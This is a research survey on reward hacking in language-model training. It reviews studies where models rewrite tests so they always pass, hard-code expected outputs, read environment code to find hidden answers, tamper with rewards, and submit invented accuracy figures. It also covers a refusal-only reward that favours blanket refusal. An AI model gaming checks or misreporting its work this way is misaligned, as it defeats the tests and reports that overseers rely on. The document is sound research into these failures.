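*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that a policy's initial hacking rate does not determine when hacking will take over. The study recorded 325 GRPO runs in which Qwen models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters solved programming problems. In 305 runs, the prompt mentioned a function called run_tests() that would check the program, but did not show the function's code. The model could write its own lenient version and receive full reward. In the other 20, passing the example tests shown in the prompt was enough, so a model could hard-code the expected outputs. Deng and colleagues defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hacked.

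Some policies that started training with a higher rate of hacking reached this point much later than others that started with a lower rate. The timing also varied for the same policy across training recipes, and across repeated runs of one recipe. More rollouts per problem could make the onset earlier, as could a curriculum that began with easy problems. The curriculum may have had this effect because it grouped the hard problems at the end, where few honest solutions competed with the hacks.

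To predict the onset of hacking, Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks the probabilities of solving each problem honestly, hacking it and failing. At each step it draws a batch of outcomes and updates the probabilities, including those for problems outside the batch. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model, then predicted the median onset for eight training recipes on the larger one. The average error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% when predicting from five real runs of the same recipe. Both errors were zero for one recipe, probably because hacking never took over. Without that recipe, the averages are about 12.9% and 26.9%.

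They also used the simulator to choose four orderings of the same problems. In real training, hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average with these orderings than with four simpler ones, and the model solved slightly more problems honestly before that happened.

The two studies are compatible because one compares loopholes within a run and the other compares runs. Within a run, every loophole faces the same learning rate, batch size and problems, so loopholes differ mainly in how often the policy tries them and how often they pass. Across runs, the training conditions change. A higher learning rate speeds up all learning, and a policy that is better at honest work has less to gain from hacking. Exposure already counts extra rollouts, since raising the number per problem from 16 to 64 quadruples N. The same increase also roughly doubles the weight that GRPO gives a very rare success, from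 √15 to √63 in the earlier calculation.

Initial rates also matter in SimHack, because the simulator starts from each problem's own hacking rate. In both studies, timing was harder to predict than ranking. In the six runs with two planted patterns, exploitation began earlier than Lyu and colleagues' formula predicted, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, but within the range they had allowed.

One result from SimHack is harder to reconcile with a ranking by propensity. In the runs with visible example tests, many of the programs that passed only those tests were simply wrong, and far fewer were clearly hard-coded. Yet hard-coding eventually dominated. It probably passes the visible tests more reliably than a faulty algorithm does, so this may be another case of a reliable loophole replacing a common one. Deng and colleagues also point to spillover between problems. The problems their simulator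 rated most likely to spread hacking were ones where the model had hard-coded answers or taken a similar shortcut.

Results from CATCH, a testbed for reward hacking in coding by Wang, Jia and colleagues (2026), fit the broad picture. Its tasks contain deliberate loopholes. According to Lyu and colleagues, the results show that a model's initial propensity to hack and the difficulty of earning reward both affect when hacking emerges.

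### Where the initial propensity comes from

Policy-gradient training finds some loopholes easily because exploiting them is already ordinary behaviour for a language model. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems whose prompts contained the correct answer, disguised as a problem number. Copying from the prompt is easy for such a model, and hacking passed 90% at around step 20. Accuracy rose steeply on the training problems but not on the test problems. They also studied multiple-choice logic questions, where a model can earn reward by guessing. In both cases the hacking is hard to see because the model's written reasoning may look plausible.

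Developers can also accidentally introduce a propensity to hack, for example through fine-tuning data that contains a few hacked solutions. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) introduced one deliberately in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, the Anthropic study whose findings on deception and sabotage the previous section described. Before reinforcement learning, they taught a model about reward hacks through synthetic documents or its prompt. They then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train real models, and it learned to hack.

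This design skips most of the exploration problem. It shows how reinforcement learning affects a model that already knows about an exploit, but not how long an uninformed model would take to find one. Describing the exploit before reinforcement learning, without demonstrating it, was enough to make it likely to appear in the rollouts, where training could reinforce it. Papers and blog posts describe many such exploits, so later models could learn about them from ordinary pretraining text.

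### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

Researchers disagree about how far training can move a policy from the base model, the model it starts with. Most of the evidence concerns honest problem solving, but any limit would also affect which loopholes training can find.

The usual test is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that trained models outperform base models with one attempt, but base models catch up when k is large. The paper concluded that current training mainly helps the model find solutions it could already reach in fewer attempts.

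In a replication, *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and tested it on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. They also tested a hybrid in which the base model wrote the answer, but the trained model chose the token wherever the two models' most probable tokens differed. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

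| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

In Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, which used 16 attempts per problem, a hybrid that took about 4% of its tokens from the trained model and the rest from the base model recovered 90.5% of the gain in single-attempt accuracy from training. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35%. Simple rules that inserted "Wait" or similar words made the base model worse, so the benefit depends on choosing the right token at the right point. With 256 attempts, the trained model had no lead over the base model. The hybrid's lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model was not. Zhang and colleagues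 say that their results do not show that training creates solutions the base model could never produce.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes the strongest sceptical view: reinforcement learning never introduces token choices outside the base model's distribution, so it can only select among existing solutions. The premise is true but rules out very little, because a softmax gives every token some probability. Whether reinforcement learning finds a solution depends on how improbable that solution is at the start and whether training can raise its probability in stages.

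Reinforcement learning can produce long solutions that the base model would practically never find, even when training only reweights choices the base model already makes. Suppose a solution needs 20 separate choices and the base model makes each one correctly 10% of the time. It would find the whole solution about once in 10^20 attempts. If training on easier problems raises the chance of making each choice correctly to 90%, the model succeeds in about 12% of attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a similar argument, that training on solvable sub-tasks builds reasoning paths that were absent from the base model.

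Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) also argue in *ProRL* that prolonged reinforcement learning expands a model's reasoning boundaries. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) finds that a noticeable share of the problems that the base model failed in all of 256 attempts become solvable during training. It attributes the decline in overall pass@256 to overtraining. Updating only on the problems with the lowest success rate raised pass@256 above the base model's, while updating on easier ones could lower it.

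Luck could explain part of that result. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 23% chance of solving the problem at least once in the next 256 attempts. The number of newly solvable problems is therefore convincing only to the extent that it exceeds the number of previously failed problems the base model would solve in a second batch of attempts. The finding about which problems to train on does not depend on selecting past failures in this way, so it is better evidence that pass@256 does not have to fall.

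*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts the sceptical account of standard training, but argues that a suitable curriculum can provide rewards that are missing on problems where no rollout is correct. A sequence of easier loopholes could likewise provide the rewards that lead a model to a harder one, as with the step from flattery to reward tampering.

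The 256-attempt test is also too small for loopholes that work across a whole training set, because it counts attempts at a single problem. Each of Lyu and colleagues' runs sampled 76,800 answers in 300 steps. An exploit with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear about eight times in such a run, even though 256 attempts at one problem would miss it 97% of the time. Eight rewards are far fewer than the 234 to 804 that patterns received before the policy exploited them, so a run of that size would probably be too short for the policy to learn the exploit, but a much longer one could be enough.

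### Working out an exploit within one rollout

The earlier calculation for a four-step exploit assumed that the policy takes each step independently. A capable model can instead read the code of its environment, notice a flaw and plan how to use it, all within one rollout. The probability of the exploit is then roughly

P(look for a shortcut) × P(notice the flaw, having looked) × P(use it, having noticed)

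If these probabilities are 10%, 50% and 50%, the exploit appears in 2.5% of rollouts. A batch of 2,048 would contain about 51 examples, compared with one every 78 batches for the earlier sequence of four independent 5% steps. The number of actions has little effect on this rate, because most of them follow from the decision to look.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* includes reasoning traces of this kind. In a version of Wordle that allowed only two guesses, a model read the game's source code and found that the program filled out short guesses with letters from the secret word. It planned to submit a single letter to reveal the rest. While looking through the files, it also found one containing the answer and used that. In another trace, Gemini 3.1 Pro found the flaw with short guesses but concluded that exploiting it would break the rules. It then began looking for where the game stored the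 secret word.

Although these models received no training, most of them also hacked more often as the designers made the games harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle or adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Harder games probably made the models more likely to look for a shortcut. In GRPO, difficulty also increases the reward advantage of a shortcut once the model has found it, so the two effects would add up in training. Telling the models not to hack reduced the hacking but did not eliminate it.

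Hiding the answer more thoroughly made hacking rarer. The designers moved the solution file deeper into the file system, surrounded it with decoys and finally encrypted it. Two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, used the solution every time the prompt told them where it was, and never when they had to find it themselves. Hiding the file therefore worked on these models only because they failed to find it, and better models might find it. Hacking rates already differ considerably between models, and *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) finds the same for agents that use tools.

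In the ten-game Wordle runs described earlier, training could have reinforced the search for a hack as well as the hack itself. If so, the model could also search for hacks in environments with different flaws.

Exposure is also harder to measure when the policy discovers exploits by reasoning. Lyu and colleagues needed only 4,000 samples for each policy and set of problems because they knew which patterns to look for. A developer cannot list in advance an exploit that the policy will work out from the environment's code. To estimate exposure, the developer would have to run the starting policy in the actual training environment and inspect the high-reward rollouts, including those that look like legitimate successes.

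## What counts as a loophole in supervised training?

A model in supervised training can reach a low loss without learning what its designers intended, even though it has no grader to fool. It may memorise wrong labels, rely on a feature that predicts the label only in the training data, or imitate demonstrators who cheat.

### Wrong labels, shortcuts and cheating demonstrators

Suppose 200 of 10,000 training photographs have the wrong label, such as "truck" on a picture of a frog. A network that recognises what these pictures show and gives each wrong label a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9 nats on each of them, which adds about 0.14 to its average loss. To bring the loss close to zero, it has to memorise all 200 errors, and the random-label experiments on CIFAR10 showed that networks can do this. The intended behaviour therefore scores worse than the loophole of memorising the errors,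 just as a program that follows the problem statement scores worse than one written to pass the tests when the two contradict each other.

Shortcut learning means relying on a feature that happens to predict the label in the training data. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argue that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of it. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes networks that classify images by background or texture, so they make different predictions for the same object in different surroundings.

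Suppose every cow in a dataset stands on grass and every camel on sand. A network that uses only the ground can reach the same loss as one that recognises the animals, but it will label a cow on a beach as a camel. If 5% of the photographs of each animal break the pattern, a network that uses only the ground cannot get its average loss below about 0.20 nats. A network with a lower loss must either recognise the animals or have memorised exceptions, and we cannot tell which from the training loss.

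The closest counterpart to reward hacking in supervised training is imitating demonstrations that cheat. If some example programs hard-code the test answers, the supervised loss falls as the model learns to hard-code them too. If 3% of the demonstrations cheat and nothing in the prompts indicates which, the loss is lowest for a policy that cheats 3% of the time. Supervised training therefore tends to copy the rate of cheating in its data, whereas reinforcement learning can push that rate towards 100%. If the demonstrators cheat mainly on hard problems, the model can learn to do the same.

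In all these cases, the source of the loophole is already in the dataset. Supervised training does not generate new outputs and score them, so it does not search for one that a grader would wrongly accept. Even if a grader would accept a lone "{", training does not particularly push the model to produce one unless an example contains it. More thorough training fits the examples more closely, including their errors.

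### When predictions change the data

When people act on a model's predictions, the data can change. This is called performative prediction, and *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) credits a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues with founding its study. Their setup is the same as supervised learning, except that the choice of model can influence the data.

Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, go through Perdomo and colleagues' example of a bank that predicts which customers will default on a loan. Customers with a high predicted risk may have to pay more interest, which makes them more likely to default. If D(θ) is the distribution of the data after the bank deploys model θ, there are two natural goals:

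- A **stable** model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that it produces itself.
- An **optimal** model minimises the average loss of θ on D(θ), so its effect on the data counts as well.

Suppose the bank predicts the same default probability q for everyone, and the true probability is then 0.3 + 0.6q. With squared error as the loss, the average works out at

0.3 − 0.2q²

If the bank starts at q = 0 and keeps retraining on the latest data, its prediction moves to 0.3, 0.48, 0.59 and so on towards 0.75. At 0.75 the prediction is accurate, the model is stable and the loss is about 0.19. But the optimal prediction is q = 1, which raises the default rate to 90% and cuts the loss to 0.10. The loss falls because the prediction causes more defaults and so makes the customers more predictable, which the bank surely didn't intend.

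Ordinary retraining does not find this loophole, because each round treats the latest data as fixed. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that finding the optimal model is usually much harder than finding a stable one, because it requires exploring how the data change in response to different models. They compare this search to a bandit problem, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which each choice earns a reward and does not affect later ones. A company that deployed many models and kept the one with the lowest loss would be doing this kind of search, even if it trained each model with supervised learning.

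### Countdown-Code: a few cheats in the training data

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a few cheating examples get into the supervised stage that often precedes reinforcement learning.

In the game Countdown, a player uses arithmetic on a set of numbers to reach a target, for example 57 from 6, 10, 83 and 96. The model receives one file for its solution and another with the test, and it can rewrite both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward, which the researchers kept out of training, is 1 if the expression solves the original problem. A cheat is any output with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, so the researchers could count cheats exactly without a judge.

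They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and, following common practice, kept those that passed the test. Of the 15,599 that remained, roughly 190 (about 1.2%) were cheats. Nobody had told o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it could not find a solution, for example by making the test always return True.

When Khalifa and colleagues applied GRPO directly to eight open models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The other six got better at the game. The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on the 15,599 solutions before applying GRPO. The models hardly cheated when reinforcement learning began, but several soon learned to:

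- **Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B** reached cheating rates of 80% to 90% during training. In a final test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated 96.3% of the time when it always chose the most probable token, and 85.0% of the time with ordinary sampling.
- **Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B** cheated at rates below 20%.
- **Llama 3.1 8B** stayed near zero throughout.

Fine-tuning might have had this effect even without the cheats. As a control, the researchers removed the cheats from the data, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the rest and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero, and the true reward rose to about 0.78, the highest in any condition they compared. This is strong evidence that the cheats caused the problem in that model, the only one on which they ran the control.

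The size of the effect is less surprising given how often even a rare behaviour appears in reinforcement learning. The settings appear to be 32 problems per step with eight rollouts each, or 256 rollouts. A policy that cheated at the 1.2% rate in its data would produce about three cheats per step, and all of them would pass the test. That is more exposure than Lyu and colleagues' policies had when they began to exploit a judge. Supervised training introduced the behaviour at a low rate, and reinforcement learning then made it more frequent.

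The demonstrations may also have determined how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, changed the problem instead. In the example above, it found that 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 is 175 and changed the target from 57 to 175. This comparison is only suggestive because the two models also differ in size.

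### How many cheats does it take?

Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of cheats in a dataset of 2,000 examples, then applied reinforcement learning to three small models. The table gives approximate cheating rates late in training.

| Model | 5% cheats | 10% or 20% cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |

Cheating took longest to emerge at the 5% dose in all three models. Every condition had 2,000 examples, so the three doses contained 100, 200 and 400 cheats, and the number of cheats rose together with their share. The researchers nonetheless conclude that the share drives the effect, in contrast to earlier work on data poisoning, which found that a fixed number of bad examples is enough whatever the size of the dataset.

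Their first experiment helps separate the two. Llama 3.2 3B stayed below 20% after training on about 190 cheats among 15,599 examples, but reached about 80% after training on 100 cheats among 2,000. Fewer cheats had a larger effect when they made up a larger share of the examples. This supports the researchers' conclusion, although the larger dataset also contained many more honest solutions, which may have left the model with less to gain from cheating.

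Honest examples may have reduced cheating in Qwen2.5-3B too. Its instruction-tuned version reached a cheating rate of about 60% without any fine-tuning on Countdown, compared with 19% after fine-tuning on data with 5% cheats. If these runs are comparable, fine-tuning on a dataset that is 95% honest can reduce cheating in a model that would otherwise have discovered it.

Cheating also spread beyond Countdown. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the researchers showed the models up to three tests per problem, hid the rest, and used another language model to identify cheats among the programs that passed the visible tests. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of cheats rose from 3% before training to 38% after both stages. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. The models usually hard-coded the visible answers instead of rewriting the tests,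 so they seem to have learned something more general than one trick. These rates are less certain than those on Countdown because the language model's verdicts agreed only moderately to substantially with human ones.

Removing the cheats before fine-tuning requires checking each example once. Khalifa and colleagues also tried penalizing cheats later, by deducting 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward for each one. All three penalties brought cheating below 20% and let honest performance keep improving, even though a cheat still earned more than a failure. Telling the model not to tamper with the tests reduced cheating faster, but the stricter of two such prompts brought the true reward down to zero.

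### Can honest answers teach cheating?

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) took a more direct approach than Countdown-Code, using a dataset that, according to Khalifa and colleagues, consisted mostly of deliberately selected reward hacks. Its subtitle states the main finding: "Hacking harmless tasks generalizes to misaligned behavior in LLMs". This suggests that imitating cheats can have effects well beyond the demonstrated tasks. But the result is weaker evidence about ordinary training data, because a dataset made up mostly of hacks is very different from one with a few accidental cheats.

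*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) found that removing every cheating answer may not be enough either. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems, each with several tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass them all only by special-casing the wrong test. When told to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, the model did so 28% of the time.

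The researchers selected honest attempts from ten per problem, then filtered out any remaining cheats with a language-model judge and manual checks, which left 146 examples. They fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o-mini on these examples, one with the instruction that encouraged cheating still in the prompt and one with it removed, which they call re-contextualization. On new problems of the same kind, the model trained with the original prompt cheated less than before, but the model trained without the instruction cheated more.

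This probably happened because the examples included the model's written reasoning as well as its programs. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. Fine-tuning on these texts therefore also trained the model to reason about the tests without being asked.

A simple calculation shows how honest answers could then increase cheating. The probability of cheating is roughly

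P(focus on passing the tests) × P(cheat, given that focus)

Suppose that before training, a model focuses on the tests 5% of the time and cheats in 40% of those cases, so it cheats 2% of the time overall. If training on honest answers makes it focus on the tests 32% of the time but cheat in only 20% of those cases, its overall cheating rate rises to 6.4%. A model that already focuses on the tests 90% of the time has little room to do so more often, so the same training would mostly reduce its cheating.

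The results on other models fit this account. Training on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers without the instruction increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. In every model, training without the instruction led to more cheating than training with it. Because the effect carried over to other models, it probably does not depend entirely on hidden patterns that only GPT-4o-mini could pick up from its own outputs.

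Azarbal and colleagues also report that training on honest answers without the instruction produced nearly as much cheating as training only on cheating answers with the instruction. A commenter objected that this comparison changes both the answers and the prompt, so it overstates how harmful the honest answers are. The researchers also didn't train a model on the programs without the reasoning, which would test the explanation directly. They tried only one kind of coding task and a multiple-choice variant, and they think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models reward hack. Still, the results show that selecting only examples with honest outcomes does not guarantee an honest model, because the rest of each example also affects what the model learns.

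### Supervised updates inside a search for reward

Filtered fine-tuning, also called rejection sampling fine-tuning, blurs the line between supervised and reinforcement learning because the model imitates its own high-scoring outputs. Developers often call the process expert iteration when they repeat it several times. The original version of expert iteration used a search procedure to produce better outputs than the model could alone, but versions for language models often just sample outputs from the model.

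Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, describe a version called ReST-EM. Each round samples solutions from the latest model, keeps those that pass and fine-tunes the original model on them. With pass/fail rewards, the ideal result of a round is

π_new(y) = π_old(y) r(y) / P(pass)

where r(y) is 1 if output y passes and 0 otherwise. Unlike policy-gradient training, each round is ordinary supervised learning on a fixed dataset. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that dropping the failures gives the training objective an upper bound. It also keeps the model closer to the policy that produced the samples, which limits progress until the next round of sampling.

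Over several rounds, however, the process becomes a search for reward and can amplify loopholes. Suppose a model either attempts a problem honestly or uses a loophole, and cannot tell in advance which honest attempts will pass. Each round multiplies the odds of using the loophole by the loophole's pass rate divided by the honest pass rate. If the loophole passes 99% of the time and honest attempts pass 5% of the time, the odds rise about 20-fold per round. Starting from one use in 1,000, the loophole would account for about 2% of attempts after one round, 28% after two and 89% after three. If honest attempts pass 60% of the time, the loophole would take 14 rounds to reach half of all attempts. These figures assume that the pass rates stay fixed, the model fits the filtered data perfectly and the sample is large enough to include the loophole.

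Developers may stop well before 14 rounds. Singh and colleagues saw diminishing returns after a couple of rounds, possibly because the model was overfitting to a small set of problems. They also found a loophole in a related method that gives the model the correct answer and asks it to write a solution. In preliminary experiments, the method produced many more solutions with the right answer but faulty reasoning. A filter that checks only the answer keeps these solutions, and the next round trains the model to imitate them.

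*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) used expert iteration to train GPT-4o-mini on a close copy of Denison and colleagues' curriculum, which runs from flattery to reward tampering. The paper compared two ways of producing the training examples. In the standard method, the model had one attempt at each task. In the other, it had up to five attempts in a row, saw its reward after each and reflected on how to improve. Both methods had the same output-token budget and used the same kind of supervised update.

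With reflection, the trained model tampered with its reward in two of three runs, although only rarely. It never did so with the standard method, but two of that method's three runs stopped early because they produced fewer than ten successful examples to train on. Even before any fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini falsified a particular checklist in about 2% of sequences of attempts with reflection, compared with none of 10,000 single attempts. Three runs per method are too few to estimate how much reflection increases tampering. But since both methods updated the model in the same way, the results suggest that what it learned depended on how widely it searched for examples.

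Results differ on whether expert iteration raises reward more effectively than policy gradients. In *Echo Chamber* (2025), which trained models with 150 million parameters on mathematics, expert iteration consistently did worse than PPO and shifted more slowly towards a single answer format. The paper suggests that restarting each round from the same base model slowed the shift. In *HexIt* (2026), a small experiment on dividing three-dimensional solids into blocks, expert iteration improved the policy, while every policy-gradient method tried made it worse. However, the policy-gradient methods trained on a different, shaped reward, so the type of update may not explain the difference.

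In another hybrid, a teacher model scores a student model's outputs, which can also amplify rare bad behaviour. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) ranked a student's responses by the teacher's score before training. The highest-scoring responses were more often correct in one setup, but in another the teacher gave high scores to rare, pathological responses. Training made these responses common until the student's performance collapsed. Excluding them from the updates allowed the student to recover.

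## Does reinforcement learning exploit flawed objectives more than supervised training?

Reinforcement learning can lead a language model that hardly ever exploited flawed objectives to do so often. It is harder to establish whether supervised training on the same flawed signal would do as much harm, because most studies comparing the two methods also change the data, the signal or the amount of training.

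### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Take the coding model again, with tests that accept some programs that special-case them. A fair comparison of the two methods would hold five things fixed:

- the base model, so that both methods start with the same propensity to special-case
- the tasks, because exploits spread mainly where honest attempts tend to fail
- the flawed signal, so that the same tests supply the reward in reinforcement learning and select the programs for supervised fine-tuning
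- the amount of training, because a method that barely changes the model will barely change how often it cheats
- access to the loophole, because a model that imitates only hand-checked programs has no chance to learn special-casing from them

The last condition is hard to meet because in reinforcement learning the policy produces its own data, so its access to the loophole changes as it learns. Researchers could give both methods the same fixed set of outputs, which would isolate the effect of the update rule but remove the search that makes reinforcement learning distinctive. Or they could give both methods the same tests and sampling budget, then let each collect data in its usual way. A developer choosing between methods needs the second comparison. The natural supervised method to include would be repeated filtered fine-tuning, which can also amplify a loophole from round to round.

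None of the studies below meets all five conditions and also counts exploits.

### Finished models with different post-training

*Reward Hacking Benchmark*, by Kunvar Thaman, compares 13 finished models from four developers on the same multi-step jobs, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Each model attempted 40 independent task instances and 35 chains of up to seven dependent steps. Thaman used fixed rules to find exploits in the logs of these attempts. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers next to a large log and copied the answers instead of searching the log. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the code that checked submissions, found that it never loaded the trained model, and submitted invented accuracy figures with an empty model file.

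The table shows how often 11 of the models used an exploit, as a percentage of evaluations. The hard variants take more work to solve honestly but offer the same exploits.

| Developer | Model | Standard tasks | Hard variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 | 9.7 |
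| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| OpenAI | o3-mini | 7.1 | 13.8 |
| OpenAI | o4-mini | 8.4 | 15.2 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

The DeepSeek pair is the most informative because both models share an architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly with supervised fine-tuning, but applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model to make R1-Zero. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

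However, the two models differ in their whole post-training, not only in the use of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero skipped the supervised stage in which a model usually learns how an assistant should behave. It may exploit flaws because it missed that stage or because its training rewarded similar exploits, and the benchmark cannot distinguish between these explanations. Thaman therefore calls the comparison observational.

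There is also reason to be cautious about the exact percentages. The confidence intervals are consistent with about 275 scored evaluations per model, or roughly 70 for each of the four task families. With 70 evaluations, the smallest possible nonzero rate would be 1.4%, yet the paper reports 0.4% for V3 on one family. This doesn't cast doubt on the large gap between V3 and R1-Zero, but small differences between models mean little.

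For the other developers, too, the model with more emphasis on reinforcement learning for reasoning has the higher rate. These comparisons are even weaker, because Thaman's contrasting group, the "production-aligned" models, includes models whose developers also used reinforcement learning as one part of a broader process. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also older than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the newer model's lower rate could reflect improvements in Anthropic's later training.

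Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had no recorded exploits on the standard tasks, which puts their true rates below about 1.3%. Heavy post-training that includes reinforcement learning therefore does not always lead to frequent exploitation. On the hard variants, their rates were 1.8% and 1.2%. Neither increase is statistically significant alone, but the rates of all 13 models went up. The relative gap between DeepSeek's R1-Zero and V3 was smaller on the hard variants, where R1-Zero's rate was about six times V3's, compared with about 23 times on the standard tasks.

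Thaman also hardened the environment, for example by moving the grader out of the agent's reach and removing files that the task did not require. Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed (83.2% and 82.8%). The models were the same in both conditions, so access to loopholes made an eightfold difference without any change in training. (The 13 rates on standard tasks average 4.6%, so the 6.5% must come from a different weighting or set of runs.)

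In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested four pairs of open models in eight settings. In each pair, developers had produced the second model by training the first one further. In one setting, an agent has to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty, and the check accepts any answer in the right format. Inventing an answer counts as an exploit. Another setting is a coding problem with one incorrect test.

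The second model exploited flaws more often in all four pairs, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. From DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1, the increase was 56%, far less than the 23-fold gap between V3 and R1-Zero in Thaman's benchmark. R1 and R1-Zero are different models and the tasks also differ, so neither figure is a general estimate of how much reinforcement learning increases exploitation.

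The smallest increase came from the OLMo pair, whose starting model had already learned to reason by imitating text from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Both had been trained with reinforcement learning, so the starting model may have copied some of their tendency to exploit flaws. Its developers then trained it further with reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse responses. This pair therefore comes closest to comparing supervised and reinforcement learning on reasoning, but the second model had more training and a mixture of methods.

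Greater ability explains part of the increase across the four pairs, because the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on complicated tasks to reach the exploit. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also could not tell whether training had rewarded similar exploits or had taught a style of reasoning that makes exploits easier to find.

Among more recent agents, exploitation is common enough to distort measurements of ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure to over 270 hours if it counted as success.

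The range is so wide partly because the estimate comes from a curve of success rate against task length. If a model cheats on the longest tasks and those runs count as successes, the curve may not fall to 50% until task lengths far beyond any in the test. METR does not regard the figures as robust. They are good evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in its test tasks, but they concern one finished model. Without a comparison model that had the same training except for reinforcement learning, nobody can tell from these figures what caused the cheating.

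### Training on a reward with a known flaw

Researchers get better evidence about causes when they build the flaw into the objective themselves. In the coding tasks of *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a vacuous definition could earn the same maximum reward as a correct solution. The base model never exploited this, but after reinforcement learning it did so 49.8% of the time under the system prompt used in training. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the exploit, but it also kept accuracy within three points of the base model's.

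The model and tasks were the same before and after, so this is strong evidence that reinforcement learning on that reward caused the exploitation. But the comparison is with no further training, so it doesn't show what supervised training would have done. Countdown-Code used the same flawed test for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but Khalifa and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a model that had already been fine-tuned, so the amount of training differed.

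In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) also trained models in two stages. Their Qwen models, with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning on reference answers written by a larger model, then continued training with GRPO and one of several flawed rewards.

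The crudest reward looked only at whether the model refused:

| | Refuses | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Risky request | +3 | −3 |
| Harmless request | −1.5 | +1.5 |

If a model estimates that a request is risky with probability p, its expected reward is 4.5p − 1.5 for refusing and 1.5 − 4.5p for answering, so refusing is better whenever p is above one third. About 36% of the requests in the main training set were risky, so a policy that refused everything would average +0.12, and one that answered everything would average −0.12. These figures leave out small adjustments for length and repetition. A policy that always decided correctly would average about 2.04, so blanket refusal is far from optimal, but it is a crude strategy that a model can follow without using the image. The reward also didn't depend on the content of answers, so a generic reply to a harmless question received as much reward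 as a good one.

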